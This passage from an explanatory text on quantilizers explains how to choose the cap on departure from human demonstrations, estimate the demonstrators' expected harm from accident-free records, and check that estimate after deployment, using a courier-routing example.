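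A cap sacrifices much less quality when quality varies gradually. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the best hundredth 2.67 and the best thousandth 3.37. Raising ρ from 1 to 10 can therefore raise the average score by 1.75 standard deviations, while raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.70, though both increases multiply the limit on harm by ten.

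A designer can also make a good action more common in the demonstrations. If reviewers inspect the new road and find it safe, they can tell the couriers about it. Once the couriers use it 10 per cent of the time, a cap of ten lets the policy use it every time. The new demonstrations also provide evidence about harm, because people have driven the road often enough to notice a problem. Adding the policy's own output to the dataset would also make the action more common, but without that human judgement, and it would loosen the cap relative to the original demonstrators.

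### Choosing the cap

In principle, the earlier rule for q gives the largest safe cap as ρ = r/k, where r is the tolerable expected cost and k is the demonstrators' expected cost. For a series of unrelated decisions, r and k are both costs per decision.

The designer might instead pick the q that maximises Carey's guarantee, which is the quantilizer's average proxy reward minus k/q. In the courier example, this choice is very sensitive to k. If the designer estimates k at 0.003 in units of reward, meaning each C does harm worth 3 units, the best q is 0.001 and the quantilizer always takes C. If the estimate is 0.005, meaning each C does harm worth 5 units, the best q is 0.101 and the quantilizer takes B 99 per cent of the time.

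Estimating k is hardest for harms that don't appear in the data. If a harm has probability p, the chance of seeing none in N independent records is (1−p)^N, which falls below 5 per cent when p is above about 3/N. So a designer who reviews 10,000 records and finds no harm can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is below 3 in 10,000. If each harm counts as 1, k could be as high as 0.0003, and a cap of ten would then allow an expected harm of up to 0.003.

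With a cap of ρ and a target accident rate of r, a designer who relies on clean records alone needs about 3ρ/r of them. If the cap is ten, keeping accidents below one in 10,000 deliveries takes 300,000 records without an accident, and keeping them below one in a million takes 30 million. The reviewers must also be able to recognise the harm. If they miss subtle security flaws in programs, for example, their clean records are very weak evidence of safety.

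This calculation also requires a maximum cost. Without one, no number of clean records can put an upper limit on k, because a one-in-a-billion harm could be large enough to dominate the average. Other evidence can help. For example, a delivery company with one month of detailed recordings may have twenty years of accident reports, and insurers may have reports from thousands of companies. These reports can be used to estimate k only if the people in them worked under conditions similar to those of the demonstrators.

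The designer can also check the estimate after deployment. If k is 0.0001 accidents per delivery and the cap is ten, accidents should average at most one per 1,000 deliveries. At that rate, the probability of three accidents in the first 100 deliveries would be less than one in 5,000 if accidents were independent. If this happens, either the demonstrators were more dangerous than the designer believed or the trained policy has exceeded its cap, and the designer should go back to plain imitation or human couriers while finding out which.
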